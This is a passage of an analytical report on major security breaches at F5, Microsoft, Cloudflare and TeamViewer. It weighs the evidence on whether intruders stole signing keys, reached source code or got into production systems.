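The press report overstated what F5 had admitted. The evidence shows that the intruders were in the BIG-IP development environment, but not that they controlled the production of updates. It is not known whether they entered the build and release pipelines.

### The signing keys

F5 replaced its software-signing certificates and keys in October 2025. heise online's *Data theft at network provider F5* inferred that the intruders had apparently stolen the old keys, which it thought was hard to reconcile with F5's claim that the build process was unaffected. Ryan Dewhurst of the security firm watchTowr was more cautious, telling The Stack (*F5 admits major sustained breach. Source code, undisclosed vulns. stolen*) that F5 had not ruled out a theft and that malicious updates signed with stolen keys could look exactly like real ones.

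Replacing keys is a sensible precaution after a long intrusion, so it is weak evidence of theft on its own. The timing is odd, since F5 replaced its keys on 13 October, two months after discovering the breach and two days before announcing it. It may have waited because new keys would have alerted customers while the breach was still secret.

Someone with a stolen signing key could also bypass everything the reviewers checked by writing a false update elsewhere, signing it and installing it on a chosen target, without touching F5's code or pipelines. Older BIG-IP versions can't verify software signed with the new keys, according to heise online, and presumably trust the old keys until their owners update them. The public record does not show where F5 kept the old keys or whether they were in an HSM.

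### Uneven controls

Burger wrote that F5's main lesson so far was that its controls had been "uneven", without saying where they were strong or weak. One weak spot was probably the edge of the corporate network, where the intruders reportedly got in through F5's own product. He mentioned that the company was now running CrowdStrike's detection software on its BIG-IP devices there.

His remark is consistent with the losses, since the intruders got into BIG-IP's development environment but apparently not NGINX's. F5 had bought NGINX six years earlier, and acquired systems sometimes stay separate for years. But F5 has not explained why the intruders stayed out of NGINX, and they may have cared more about BIG-IP.

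Uneven controls also make the company's negative findings harder to assess, because monitoring may have been weak in the same places as security. The findings are reassuring about NGINX and the cloud services only if those parts of the company were well run.

### A flaw that was worse than F5 thought

A 2026 finding makes the theft of F5's notes look more serious. On 15 October 2025, the day it disclosed the breach, F5 also published a flaw in the part of BIG-IP that controls users' access to applications, as the date in a notice by NCSC Ireland confirms. F5 believed attackers could use the flaw only to make the system stop working. In March, NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) reported that new information showed attackers could use it to run their own programs on the device, and were reportedly already doing so. The flaw's severity score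 rose from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10.

Beazley Security (2025), the security arm of an insurer, predicted in October that the intruders would use the stolen information against F5's customers. Beazley Security (2026) considered this prediction correct, writing that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data". This is plausible, since the October updates fixed high-severity flaws in the stolen information, according to Burger, and F5 had rated this flaw as high. Someone with both the notes and the source code could have noticed what F5 had missed.

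But the updates had been public for five months by then. Attackers can find out what the firm repaired without stolen notes, by comparing the fixed program with the old version. Beazley Security's conclusion seems to rest mostly on the order of events, so it remains a guess.

The new rating shows the limits of F5's assurances in October. The company had said it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or would let attackers run programs remotely, and the reviewers had found no critical ones. Both F5 and the reviewers may have been sincere. The flaw may have been outside the code the reviewers examined, or they may have underestimated it, as F5 did.

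### Verdicts on reading and altering

| Environment | Entry and reading | Altering | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SolarWinds source repository | Undetermined. The company believes the intruders took code. | None found | Moderate. CrowdStrike's analysis explains how the repository stayed clean. |
| SolarWinds build system | Crossed | The intruders altered Orion | Very strong. Investigators recovered Sunspot and the altered releases. |
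| 3CX build environments, Windows and macOS | Crossed | The hackers altered both apps | Strong. Mandiant found malware in both, though the exact point of alteration is unclear. |
| F5's BIG-IP development environment | Crossed | None found | Strong for the theft, which F5 admitted. Moderate for the absence of changes. |
| F5's BIG-IP build and release pipelines | Undetermined | None found | Moderate for the absence of changes, since F5 set the scope of the reviews. |
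| F5's NGINX development environment and cloud services | Held | None found | Weak. It rests on F5's word and on logs of unknown length. |
| F5's customer records | Held for the main systems. Some customer details were outside the boundary. | None reported | Weak for the main systems, strong for the details that leaked. |

SolarWinds' normal signing process signed the product the intruders had altered, so they did not need to steal a key. The same probably happened at 3CX, although the published accounts do not rule out a stolen key. It is undetermined whether F5's signing keys were compromised.

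F5 could still greatly strengthen its case that the intruders did not alter its software by rebuilding every BIG-IP release since late 2023 and comparing the results with customers' copies. The comparison would not show who had logged in to the build servers, and the logs from the first months of the intrusion may no longer exist.

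## Microsoft, 2021 to 2023: the stolen signing key

It is unclear whether F5's intruders took a signing key, but Microsoft's intruders certainly had one. In May and June 2023, Chinese hackers used it to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft's policy was that the key should never leave the isolated production environment. The Cyber Safety Review Board examined the case for months with Microsoft's cooperation, so more is public about this key store than about any other in these cases, but how the key got out is still unknown.

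### How a signing key opens a mailbox

A Microsoft mailbox opens to anyone who presents a token with a valid signature. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) explains that an identity service signs each token with a private key, and the mail system checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. The mail system treats a valid signature as proof that the identity service has already checked the password, so it does not check the password itself.

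A thief with the private key therefore needs neither the password nor the owner's phone. Changing the password shut the intruders out at Yahoo, but it would not have worked at Microsoft, because one key signed the tokens for all consumer accounts and the thief could sign a new token.

Microsoft runs two identity systems with separate keys. One is for consumers using services such as Outlook.com and Hotmail, and the other, now called Entra ID, is for businesses and governments. The stolen key was a consumer key that Microsoft had issued in 2016.

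The intruders wrote scripts that used forged tokens to download emails, attachments and whole conversations. A design flaw in Outlook's web service helped them keep their access. After getting in with a forged token, they could request a genuine access token from the service, and later present that one to get another.

### What the intruders read

The intruders got into accounts at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. The victims included US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the department's victims were preparing the secretary of state's visit to Beijing that June.

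The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual programs reading mailboxes, and it went off in mid-June. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had.

Microsoft first assumed that the intruders were stealing genuine tokens from infected devices. On its advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be unrelated to the attack. On 26 June, Microsoft's analysts found that the intruders were opening business accounts with tokens signed by a consumer key. None of Microsoft's systems signs tokens that way, so every such token had to be a forgery. Investigators could therefore reliably find the intruders' requests, which makes the count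 of victims more trustworthy than most such figures.

The count covers only the period in the surviving logs. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because Microsoft's standard retention period was 30 days and such logs would have gone back only to about that date. However, Microsoft also first saw the group's dedicated servers for using the tokens on 15 May, which supports a mid-May start.

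The intruders used forged tokens to obtain messages from mail servers that stayed under Microsoft's control throughout. The verdict for the mail service is therefore "used in place", and the evidence for it is very strong.

Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 at the time and had renamed it Antique Typhoon by August 2024. In July 2023 the company had moderate confidence that the group was based in China. The group's activity followed Chinese office hours, which is weak evidence, but its choice of victims also suggests a base in China. Google's analysts have connected at least one entity associated with the group to both Operation Aurora and the RSA breach.

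### The engineer from an acquired firm

Microsoft knows of only one earlier intrusion into its network by the same group. In April 2020, the company bought Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G mobile technology. Microsoft believes the group had already hacked an Affirmed engineer's device because of the engineer's expertise in that field. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials without discovering the hack, and the device could then connect to its corporate network.

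The intruders captured a login token and replayed it to pass as the engineer. They were in the corporate network between April and August 2021. They read documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, looking especially for information on identity systems and how the company manages Azure, its cloud platform. Microsoft believes they obtained sensitive data about authentication. Staff kept these documents on the corporate network, outside the isolated production environment.

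Microsoft required a separate account for production, so the engineer's corporate identity should not have worked there. Neither Microsoft nor the Board has reported that the intruders entered production. To connect the 2021 intrusion with the stolen key, Microsoft therefore had to explain how the key could have left production and reached the intruders.

### The crash dump explanation

In September 2023, Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation and gave this account:

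1. In April 2021, the consumer signing system crashed and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program's memory.
2. Crash dumps are supposed to leave out sensitive data. A race condition, which is an error that depends on the exact timing of events, left the signing key in this one.
3. Microsoft's systems did not detect the key in the dump.
4. Staff believed the dump was harmless and moved it from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Microsoft described this as its standard process.
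5. A scan for credentials missed the key there too.
6. The intruders took over the engineer's corporate account, which had access to the debugging environment, and copied the dump.

Microsoft had no logs of the last step and called this only the most probable explanation. But it stated the earlier steps as findings and said it had corrected the faults that put the key in the dump and kept its checks from detecting it.

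The account was attractive because it explained the theft without a break-in to production. In this version, staff had moved the key out through a permitted connection, and the intruders had found it in the one place where Microsoft knew they had been. On these facts the verdict would have been "outside the boundary".

### The correction

In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction to the top of the same web page, saying it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. The race condition would have affected only whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key was in it. Moving dumps out was not standard practice, but Microsoft had not prohibited it, so it could have happened.

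Microsoft's correction did not withdraw its claims about the initial crash or the later account hack, but nothing now connected either event to the key. Microsoft kept a less specific version as its "leading hypothesis", in which unspecified operational errors let key material out and the intruders reached it in a debugging environment.

The Board, however, reports that soon after publishing the September account, Microsoft concluded that the crash dump theory was no more probable than other theories. The two statements are compatible if Microsoft thought the key had left production in some other form, but the company did not describe one.

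Microsoft told the Board that the errors in its account were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers were judging the safety of Microsoft's cloud on the assumption that the company had found and fixed the flaw.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the intruders got the key and assigned a team to each. The hypotheses included an insider who stole the key when it was created and an adversary with a quantum computer able to break the encryption. The teams had to try to prove how the theft happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would now notice if it did. They were still working nine months after the discovery. In April 2025, Microsoft was still describing the methods it "suspects" the intruders used.

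### Which verdict fits the key

Any verdict must fit three facts. The intruders had a working copy of the key. Microsoft found no evidence that the perimeter of its signing system was breached. The company lacked the logs or other forensic data to establish how or when the key was stolen.

A verdict of "crossed" would mean that the intruders broke into the signing system. Microsoft found no evidence of this, but that is not very reassuring, because it also found no evidence that the key left by any other route, and the key must have left somehow. The theft could have happened at any time from 2016. Microsoft wrote in July 2023 that it had "substantially hardened" its key-issuing systems since it issued the key, partly by isolating them more. The boundary was therefore weaker in the key's early years than in 2023, and any traces of an intruder who crossed it then might not have survived.

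If the theft happened "outside the boundary", the intruders found a copy of the key on the corporate network. This explanation fits the 2021 intrusion, the group's search for identity data and the lack of a rule against moving crash dumps. Its main weakness is that nobody has found the copy. Microsoft expanded its investigation to scan its network for the key, but by the end of the Board's review it had no evidence that anyone had moved the key inappropriately. Someone could have deleted the file before 2023, but a search would also find nothing if the file had never existed.

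The choice of key slightly favours a stray copy over a breach of the signing system. An intruder with full access to that system could have taken current keys, or an enterprise key made for the accounts they wanted. Microsoft reported that its enterprise keys were unaffected. The group used a seven-year-old consumer key that opened government mail only because of a software flaw. Someone who found a forgotten file could use only the key in it. But an intruder who breached the signing system years earlier, when the key was new, would also have ended up with an old key.

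As soon as Microsoft invalidated the key, the group tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which also suggests that it had no second stolen key. Such a key would not have been useful for long, because Microsoft replaced its other signing keys within about a week. The Board considered it unresolved whether the intruders had taken other keys.

Microsoft found no evidence of an insider and thought one unlikely. An insider case would not fit the five verdicts well, because an employee with access does not need to cross a boundary.

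Whether the intruders broke into the isolated environment to get the key is undetermined. They seem somewhat more likely to have found a copy outside it, but the evidence for either explanation is weak. The evidence that isolation failed to protect the key, even if nobody broke in, is much stronger. Unless the intruders calculated the key, for example with a quantum computer that nobody is known to have had, a copy left an environment that Microsoft described as "highly isolated and restricted".

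### A consumer key that opened government mail

A second separation, between consumer and enterprise keys, should have limited the theft's effects to consumer accounts and protected the State Department. But that separation had disappeared the year before, and no one had noticed.

In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems in one place, because customers wanted to build applications that accepted both kinds of account. A program that used the combined list had to check that the signature was valid and that the key was allowed to sign for that type of account. Microsoft explained the second check in its documentation, but the software library it gave developers performed only the first.

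The mail system began using the combined list in 2022. According to Microsoft, its developers wrongly assumed that the library made both checks, so they did not add the second one. From then on, the mail system accepted business-account tokens signed with a consumer key.

This separation depended entirely on a rule in software. Mail worked normally without the rule because every genuine user presented a token with the right signature, so only someone who tried the wrong key would have discovered the flaw. The Board reports that Microsoft does not know when the intruders discovered it, and that Microsoft speculates they did so by trial and error. The company believed they had been studying its technology in test accounts.

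The flaw also helps explain the two-year gap between the intrusion into the corporate network and the known forgeries. If the group already had the key in 2021, it could not yet have used it to read government mail this way.

Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded in *Compromised Microsoft Key* that the key was not limited to the two mail services Microsoft had named. The Board agreed that the intruders could have used it against other Microsoft applications, and against other companies' applications that relied on Microsoft for logins. Microsoft was confident from its logs that they had not. It thought the group had deliberately chosen few targets to reduce the risk of discovery. If so, the intruders' own caution, rather than any remaining barrier, kept the number of victims low.

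### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Microsoft built its consumer identity system more than 20 years ago, and staff replaced its signing keys by hand, at long intervals. The enterprise system replaced its keys automatically, and Microsoft intended to have the consumer system do the same. Before it did, a manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, and the company stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for aging keys.

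Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed this because of unexpected difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems, so the key remained valid. By 2023 it was no longer supposed to sign new tokens, but the mail system still accepted tokens signed with it.

| Date | Change at Microsoft | What a thief with the key could open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Issues the key | Consumer accounts |
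| March 2021 | Postpones the key's retirement | Consumer accounts, when it should have been nothing |
| 2022 | Moves the mail system to the combined key list | Business and government mail as well |
| Late June 2023 | Invalidates the key | Nothing |

If Microsoft had retired the key on time, a copy stolen in or after April 2021 would have been useless. That includes the copy in the crash dump account, which was made a month after the planned retirement. Regular replacement would not have prevented the theft, but the intruders would have had to steal each new key. They could have done that with lasting access to the signing system, but probably not if they had only found a single misplaced file.

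### The Board's advice on key storage

The Board recognised that Microsoft had separated its corporate and production environments, but found that the company had "insufficiently protected" the consumer key. It recommended further isolating the keys in dedicated systems, with hardware security modules where feasible.

An HSM would have helped under most of the theories about the theft. If the HSM does the signing, the key never enters the server's memory, so a crash dump cannot contain it. An intruder on the signing server could still have misused the key there, as at DigiNotar, but could not have copied it. Generating the key inside the HSM would also make it hard for an insider to copy it at that stage. Microsoft could therefore improve the key's protection without knowing which theory was right.

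Secure storage was only one of eight mechanisms the Board listed. Most of the others would limit the damage after a theft or help to detect it. They include frequent automatic replacement of keys and a database of issued tokens, as at Google. The Board also wanted providers to give each customer separate keys, so that one theft could not expose them all, and to tie each token to a particular session, so that a stolen one would not work elsewhere. It suggested that providers put secret data in their tokens, because a forged token without it would trigger an alarm. The Board admitted that a thief might notice the data and copy it.

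Each of the eight mechanisms was already in use at one or more large cloud providers. Amazon's system, for example, derives narrowly limited keys and signs each request so that the signature authorises only that action. Oracle requires each customer to sign requests with its own key pair. The Board wrote that any of the eight would have helped to prevent, limit or detect this intrusion. The Board was judging in hindsight, but the group had been attacking login systems since at least 2009, and the Board found that Microsoft's large competitors had redesigned their own login systems in response.

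### Microsoft's later changes

In the summer of 2023, Microsoft revoked its active consumer keys and issued new ones from the better-protected store it already used for enterprise keys. Microsoft wrote in July that its improvements would disrupt the methods it believed the intruders could have used, but it was still investigating how they had got the key.

That November, SecurityWeek reported, Microsoft announced a more ambitious plan to move the keys to HSMs and to "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while a program is working on it. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* quotes Microsoft as saying that an HSM service now generated, stored and automatically replaced the keys for both identity systems in its public and US government clouds. The Secure Future Initiative is a security programme that Microsoft began in November 2023.

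By April 2025, Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and begun moving the enterprise service. It had also added protections after its staff tested the system by attacking it. By November 2025, according to Microsoft, about 95% of the enterprise signing machines had moved.

Microsoft's signing servers may still receive copies of the keys and sign with them, since its plan covered keys in transit and in use as well as in storage. A key that never left an HSM would not need encryption in a server's memory. If the servers do sign with copies, this is less strict than having an HSM do all the signing, though an ordinary crash dump should still not expose a readable key. Microsoft may have chosen this design for speed, since the Board had accepted that traditional HSMs might not handle the largest services.

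Newer hardware could ease that problem. Microsoft now builds a tamper-resistant security chip into every new Azure server, keeping protected keys next to the programs that use them instead of in a central service. The company presents the chip as protection for Azure in general, not specifically for the token-signing keys.

Microsoft also corrected the library in 2023 to address the missing check between consumer and enterprise keys. The share of enterprise tokens within Microsoft that its standard libraries validate rose from 90% in April 2025 to more than 94% that November. The rest depend on other code, where a developer could make the same mistake again. Microsoft reported progress on two of the Board's other recommendations without giving exact figures. It said it had divided up many types of keys so that each covers less, and that it checked most critical tokens against stored records.

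Microsoft reported in July 2026 that "cross-boundary credential isolation" had reached 98.7%, up from about 94% in April 2025. This measures how far it has removed credentials that would let an intruder move from one separated environment to another. The percentage is hard to interpret, because one remaining credential could matter more than thousands of others. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) says five of the programme's 28 objectives were nearing completion. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says three have reached their target and three more are close. The company's summary does not name these objectives or update the figure for the signing machines.

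Rob Joyce, who served on the Board, gives some outside support in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), where he wrote that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security. But the percentages are the company's own, and they measure how much of its plan it has carried out. They cannot show that the plan covers the route the key took.

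## Microsoft, Cloudflare and TeamViewer, 2023 to 2024: intrusions reported to have stopped short of production

Russian intelligence got into Microsoft's corporate email in November 2023, while the company was still trying to work out how intruders had obtained its signing key. The same month, another intruder broke into Cloudflare, which runs a global network that delivers and protects websites. In June 2024, the group that had hacked Microsoft broke into TeamViewer, whose software lets people control computers remotely.

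All three firms reported that the intruder did not get into the systems that serve customers, but only Cloudflare has described attempts that failed.

### The test account at Microsoft

The intruders at Microsoft worked for the SVR, the Russian intelligence service behind the SolarWinds attack. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and other firms call it APT29 or Cozy Bear. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024), the group got in by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. It targeted a limited number of accounts, made few attempts on each to avoid locking them, and sent the traffic through home internet connections. The spraying worked on an old test account that had a guessable password and no second login step.

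The account belonged to a test *tenant*, a section of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and permissions. Microsoft's corporate email was in a different tenant, so the account should have given little access to it. Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, called the situation "nutty" and asked how a non-production test account could have access to executives' emails.

The link was an application. In Microsoft's identity system, a program can have an identity of its own and log in without a human user. Its developers register it in one tenant, and a second tenant can admit it and give it permissions there. Someone who can add a new password to the registration in the first tenant can then log in as that program in the second. Microsoft had an old test application with "elevated access" to the corporate tenant, and the intruders used it as follows:

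1. They took over the test application from inside the test tenant.
2. They created more applications, and a new user account in the corporate tenant to approve them.
3. They used the test application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes.
4. They logged in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service, as the new applications and collected employees' email.

In *Microsoft Breach*, an analysis for the security firm SpecterOps, Robbins (2024) argued that the third step shows how powerful the test application was. Only an identity with the highest rights can grant such roles, so he concluded that the intruders had "complete, unmitigated control of the Microsoft corporate tenant". He inferred this from Microsoft's description, since the company has not listed the application's permissions. Microsoft says the intruders read only a very small percentage of corporate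 accounts, which is compatible with Robbins' view if they chose to read few.

Labeling the tenant "non-production" did not limit what an intruder inside it could do elsewhere, and it probably led to weaker protection. Microsoft wrote that its current policies would require a second login step if a team set up the same tenant today. That step would have made the account harder to enter, but the application would still have had its rights in the corporate tenant.

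### From email to source repositories

The intruders first looked for what Microsoft knew about them. They read the email of senior executives and of cybersecurity and legal staff, and copied some emails and attachments. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. A week later, Microsoft (2024) announced that it had no evidence of access to "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems".

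Microsoft's earlier statement about source code held for seven weeks, until Microsoft (2024) reported on 8 March that the group had got into some source repositories and internal systems. The group was using information from the stolen emails, which contained secrets such as passwords, certificates and authentication keys, to get into other systems. *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (Bajak, 2024) reports that a spokesman would not say what source code the hackers had accessed. Microsoft had removed the hackers from the mailboxes around 13 January but was still trying to evict them from the company in March. The group had increased some of its attacks, including password spraying, as much as tenfold between January and February.

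In an amended filing to US regulators that day, Microsoft (2024) warned that "further unauthorized access may occur". It gives a similar warning in its annual report for the year to June 2026, writing that the group could still attack the company using what it took. The report gives no further detail on which repositories the group entered or whether it copied code from them.

Some of the secrets belonged to customers, who had emailed them to Microsoft. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that the group had taken correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies. CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive issued in April 2024, called this "a grave and unacceptable risk" and ordered the affected agencies to reset any exposed credentials.

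At least one of these credentials worked. *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024) reported that the group used one around January to enter a test environment that the Department of Veterans Affairs kept in Microsoft's cloud. The hackers were inside for one second, and officials thought they were probably checking that the credential was valid. The department changed the credential after Microsoft's warning in March, so the hackers may have had a working login for about two months.

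Microsoft was still finding and warning affected customers in June, when Bloomberg's *Microsoft Tells Some Clients That Russian Hackers Viewed Emails* (2024) reported that more of them were learning that the group had taken their correspondence.

### What Microsoft says held

In March, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the group had compromised "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems". This is narrower than the January statement, which also covered production systems and AI systems in general, though the difference may only be in wording.

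The hackers got into the Department of Veterans Affairs' test environment, which was in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's narrower claim can still be true if it means that nobody broke into the cloud service itself, because the hackers had a valid credential for that customer's part of it. The same applies to the corporate mailboxes. The hackers used Exchange Online, a live service that Microsoft also sells to customers, through its normal interface for applications. Nothing suggests that they controlled its servers.

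Microsoft has not named a control that stopped the intruders. A likely candidate is its rule that engineers need a separate account for production, which should make rights in the corporate tenant useless there. But the rule may not have worked as intended, since Microsoft also had not expected a test application to have such rights in the corporate tenant.

It is also unclear whether the group tried to get into production. It tried various kinds of stolen secrets, and the amended filing describes efforts to "gain, or attempt to gain" access, so some attempts probably failed. The filing mentions attempts only on source repositories and internal systems.

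No outside body has published a check of Microsoft's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board was finishing its review of the stolen signing key at the time and treated the Russian intrusion as outside its scope. But it counted the intrusion among seven reasons for finding Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and saw it as a sign that the company had not yet given security the necessary governance or priority. The Board relied on Microsoft's announcements for the facts of the intrusion.

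The emailed secrets were outside the boundary, and the evidence for this is very strong because Microsoft, CISA and a customer all confirm it. The source repositories also seem to have been outside it. Microsoft has not described what protected them, but secrets from ordinary email were enough to get in. The customer-facing systems appear to have held, but the evidence is weak. It consists of one statement by Microsoft, made while the intruders were still active, and Microsoft had already had to revise its previous statement.

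Microsoft has since tried to close the route through the test tenant. It removed 6.3 million dormant tenants, SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative overview* sets the principle that there should be "no implicit trust" between tenants or environments. In July 2026, Microsoft advised customers to inventory every tenant they own and to look first at combinations of weaknesses an attacker could use together. The advice is sensible because the intrusion combined a weak password, a missing login step and an application with excessive permissions, each of which did limited harm alone.

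### Four credentials that Cloudflare did not replace

Cloudflare's intruder got in with credentials from Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms. Hackers had broken into Okta in October 2023 and stolen its customers' credentials. On 20 October, Cloudflare (2023) announced that the breach had affected none of its customer information or systems "because of our rapid response".

That response included replacing thousands of exposed credentials, but staff missed four. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Cloudflare's February 2024 account, that staff had wrongly believed these four were unused. One was an access token and the others were service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. Together, three of them gave access to Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug tracker and source repositories, all of which used Atlassian software.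 The fourth gave access to an Amazon cloud environment behind Cloudflare's app marketplace.

The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November and got into the wiki and bug tracker the next day. They searched the wiki for terms such as "secret" and "token", and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages. In the bug tracker they opened 36 of about two million tickets, including some about bypassing the second login step and at least one about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On 16 November they created an account that looked like an employee's, in case Cloudflare disabled the stolen credentials.

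On 22 November the intruder installed Sliver, a remote-control tool, on the Atlassian server. Over the next day they viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 source repositories and packed 76 of them into archives on that server. Cloudflare could not confirm that the archives had left the company, but treated them as stolen.

Almost all of the 76 repositories concerned backups, the management of the global network, identity, remote access or the tools that configure Cloudflare's servers. A few contained encrypted secrets, which the company replaced. The selection suggests that the intruder wanted to learn how to get further into Cloudflare, and the code was valuable for that purpose. Prince and colleagues argue that Cloudflare's source code is less valuable than that of a firm that distributes software, and point out that the company already publishes much of it. Their argument is reasonable only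 for the risk that someone copies the product.

### The attempts that failed

From Cloudflare's Atlassian server, the intruder tried to reach a console server with access to a data centre in São Paulo that was not yet in service. Cloudflare says an access list was not being enforced, and that list should apparently have blocked the attempt earlier. The attempt still failed, but Cloudflare does not say what stopped it.

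Cloudflare's logs also showed failed attempts to access its build system, release management system, network configuration, internal metrics and alerting systems. The intruder had earlier failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta system and customer dashboard.

Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and staff's hardware security keys, but do not say which control stopped each failed attempt. The hardware keys may explain why the intruder got no further with stolen credentials, but most of those credentials were for service accounts. Programs use these accounts, and because a program cannot press the button on a key, the accounts usually have to work without one.

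An automated alert led to the end of the intrusion. At 15:58 on 23 November, Thanksgiving Day, the intruder added one of the stolen service accounts to an administrator group. The security team received the alert two minutes later, and staff disabled the account within 35 minutes of the alert. The last trace of the intruder dates from the following morning.

The intruder therefore had remote control of the Atlassian server for less than two days. DigiNotar's firewall also blocked many attempts, but that intruder got past it after about two weeks. Cloudflare's boundary withstood attempts by an intruder already inside the company's systems, but it did not face a long campaign.

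### Cloudflare's cleanup and the separate review

From 27 November to 5 January, much of Cloudflare's technical staff worked on a project called "Code Red". They replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 of them, and physically separated test and staging systems. They examined 4,893 systems for traces of an intruder, then reinstalled and restarted every machine in the global network. Cloudflare also sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers. They found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway.

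Cloudflare had no sign that the intruder had taken its production credentials, but it replaced them in case it had "overlooked something" in its logs. Any credential copied unnoticed would then stop working, so the outcome depended less on whether the logs were complete. The replacement took far more work than replacing four credentials in October would have.

CrowdStrike, the security firm that SolarWinds had also hired, began a separate investigation on 26 November to assess how far the intruder had got and search for any remaining presence. According to Cloudflare, CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed and agreed on the time of the last trace. Cloudflare hired CrowdStrike and summarised the findings itself, so this is weaker confirmation than an independent public report, though stronger than any Microsoft has offered.

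TechTarget noted that Cloudflare claimed in October to have mitigated an attempted attack and later had to disclose a breach. According to Cloudflare's logs, the intruder did not use the four stolen credentials until November, so the company may have been right about its systems in October. Its mistake was to treat the incident as closed while the credentials still worked.

The February account also has a small inconsistency. In it, Cloudflare says the credentials gave access to no production systems except those running Atlassian's software, and later that the intruder's access was limited to those systems. But it also says the intruder got into the Amazon environment behind the app marketplace, which was production by the usual definition if it ran a live service. Cloudflare says this environment had no connection to the global network and contained no customer or sensitive data, so the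 loss was probably minor.

The verdicts for Cloudflare are as follows:

- The wiki, bug tracker and source repositories were outside the boundary that protected the global network. The evidence is very strong, since Cloudflare counted the pages and repositories itself.
- The marketplace environment was crossed, with strong evidence, although the stolen account was meant to have access to it.
- The build system, release system and global network held. The evidence is fairly strong, because Cloudflare's logs recorded failed attempts on the first two and on the network's configuration, and CrowdStrike found nothing that contradicts this.

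The evidence is weakest on whether a state was responsible. Cloudflare believes one was, based on its conversations with colleagues in industry and government and on the intruder's methodical behavior. It named no country and published none of the evidence from those conversations.

### TeamViewer: separate servers, networks and accounts

TeamViewer is an attractive target because an intruder who could alter its product or control the platform connecting its users might reach a great many machines.

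On 26 June 2024, TeamViewer's security team noticed suspicious activity on an employee account in the corporate network. TeamViewer (2024) attributed the activity to Midnight Blizzard within days. The intruder had used the credentials of a standard employee account, but the company did not explain how the intruder got them. The intruder copied the employee directory, including names, business contact details and encrypted passwords for the corporate network.

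TeamViewer credited its "strong segregation" of corporate IT, production and the platform that connects users, which have separate servers, networks and accounts. The separate accounts are especially important in this theft because a stolen corporate password should not work in production unless the employee reused it there. TeamViewer said that it had dealt with the risk from the stolen passwords with Microsoft's help, strengthened its login procedures and started to rebuild the corporate network.

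In its first statement, on 27 June, TeamViewer said there was no evidence that the intruder had affected the product environment or customer data. By 4 July it was stating as fact that the intruder had touched neither, but it published no logs or other evidence to explain the change. The inquiry took eight days, only slightly longer than Gemalto's. TeamViewer's conclusion is much more credible, though, because it had fresh logs from an attack that had just happened, while Gemalto was examining one that was several years old.

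Microsoft was TeamViewer's outside partner in the investigation. It knew this group's methods unusually well because it had spent the previous six months investigating and fighting the group in its own network. TeamViewer presented the findings as joint results, but the published account comes only from TeamViewer.

TeamViewer called its corporate network "completely independent" from the product environment, but it did not describe how the employees who maintain the product and release new versions get into that environment. It also did not mention source code, so it is unclear whether its repositories were in the product environment or the corporate network.

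TeamViewer mentions no attempt to move from the corporate network into the other environments. The intruder may have had little time to try, since the company dated the attack to the day of its discovery. The verdict for the production environment and the connection platform is "held", with weak to moderate evidence. The employee directory was outside the boundary. TeamViewer last updated its account on 4 July 2024 and has published no correction.

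### Tested and untested boundaries

| | Microsoft | Cloudflare | TeamViewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control credited with stopping the intruder | None named | Access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys | Separate servers, networks and accounts |
| Outside confirmation | None published | CrowdStrike, as summarised by Cloudflare | Microsoft took part, but TeamViewer wrote the account |
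| Known attempts on production | None reported, though the group tried stolen secrets on other systems | Several, all refused | None reported |
| Losses | Emails, customers' secrets, access to source repositories and internal systems | Wiki pages and tickets, 76 repositories presumed stolen | Employee directory with encrypted passwords |
| Later revision | Source code added after seven weeks | October claim of containment overturned in February | None |

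A boundary has been tested if the intruder tried to get through it and the firm can show that the attempt failed. By this standard, Cloudflare's boundary was tested but TeamViewer's was not, as far as outsiders can tell. F5's untouched product lines also appear untested, because F5 reported no attempt on them. Microsoft's case is uncertain because the company has not listed the systems on which the group tried the secrets it had stolen.

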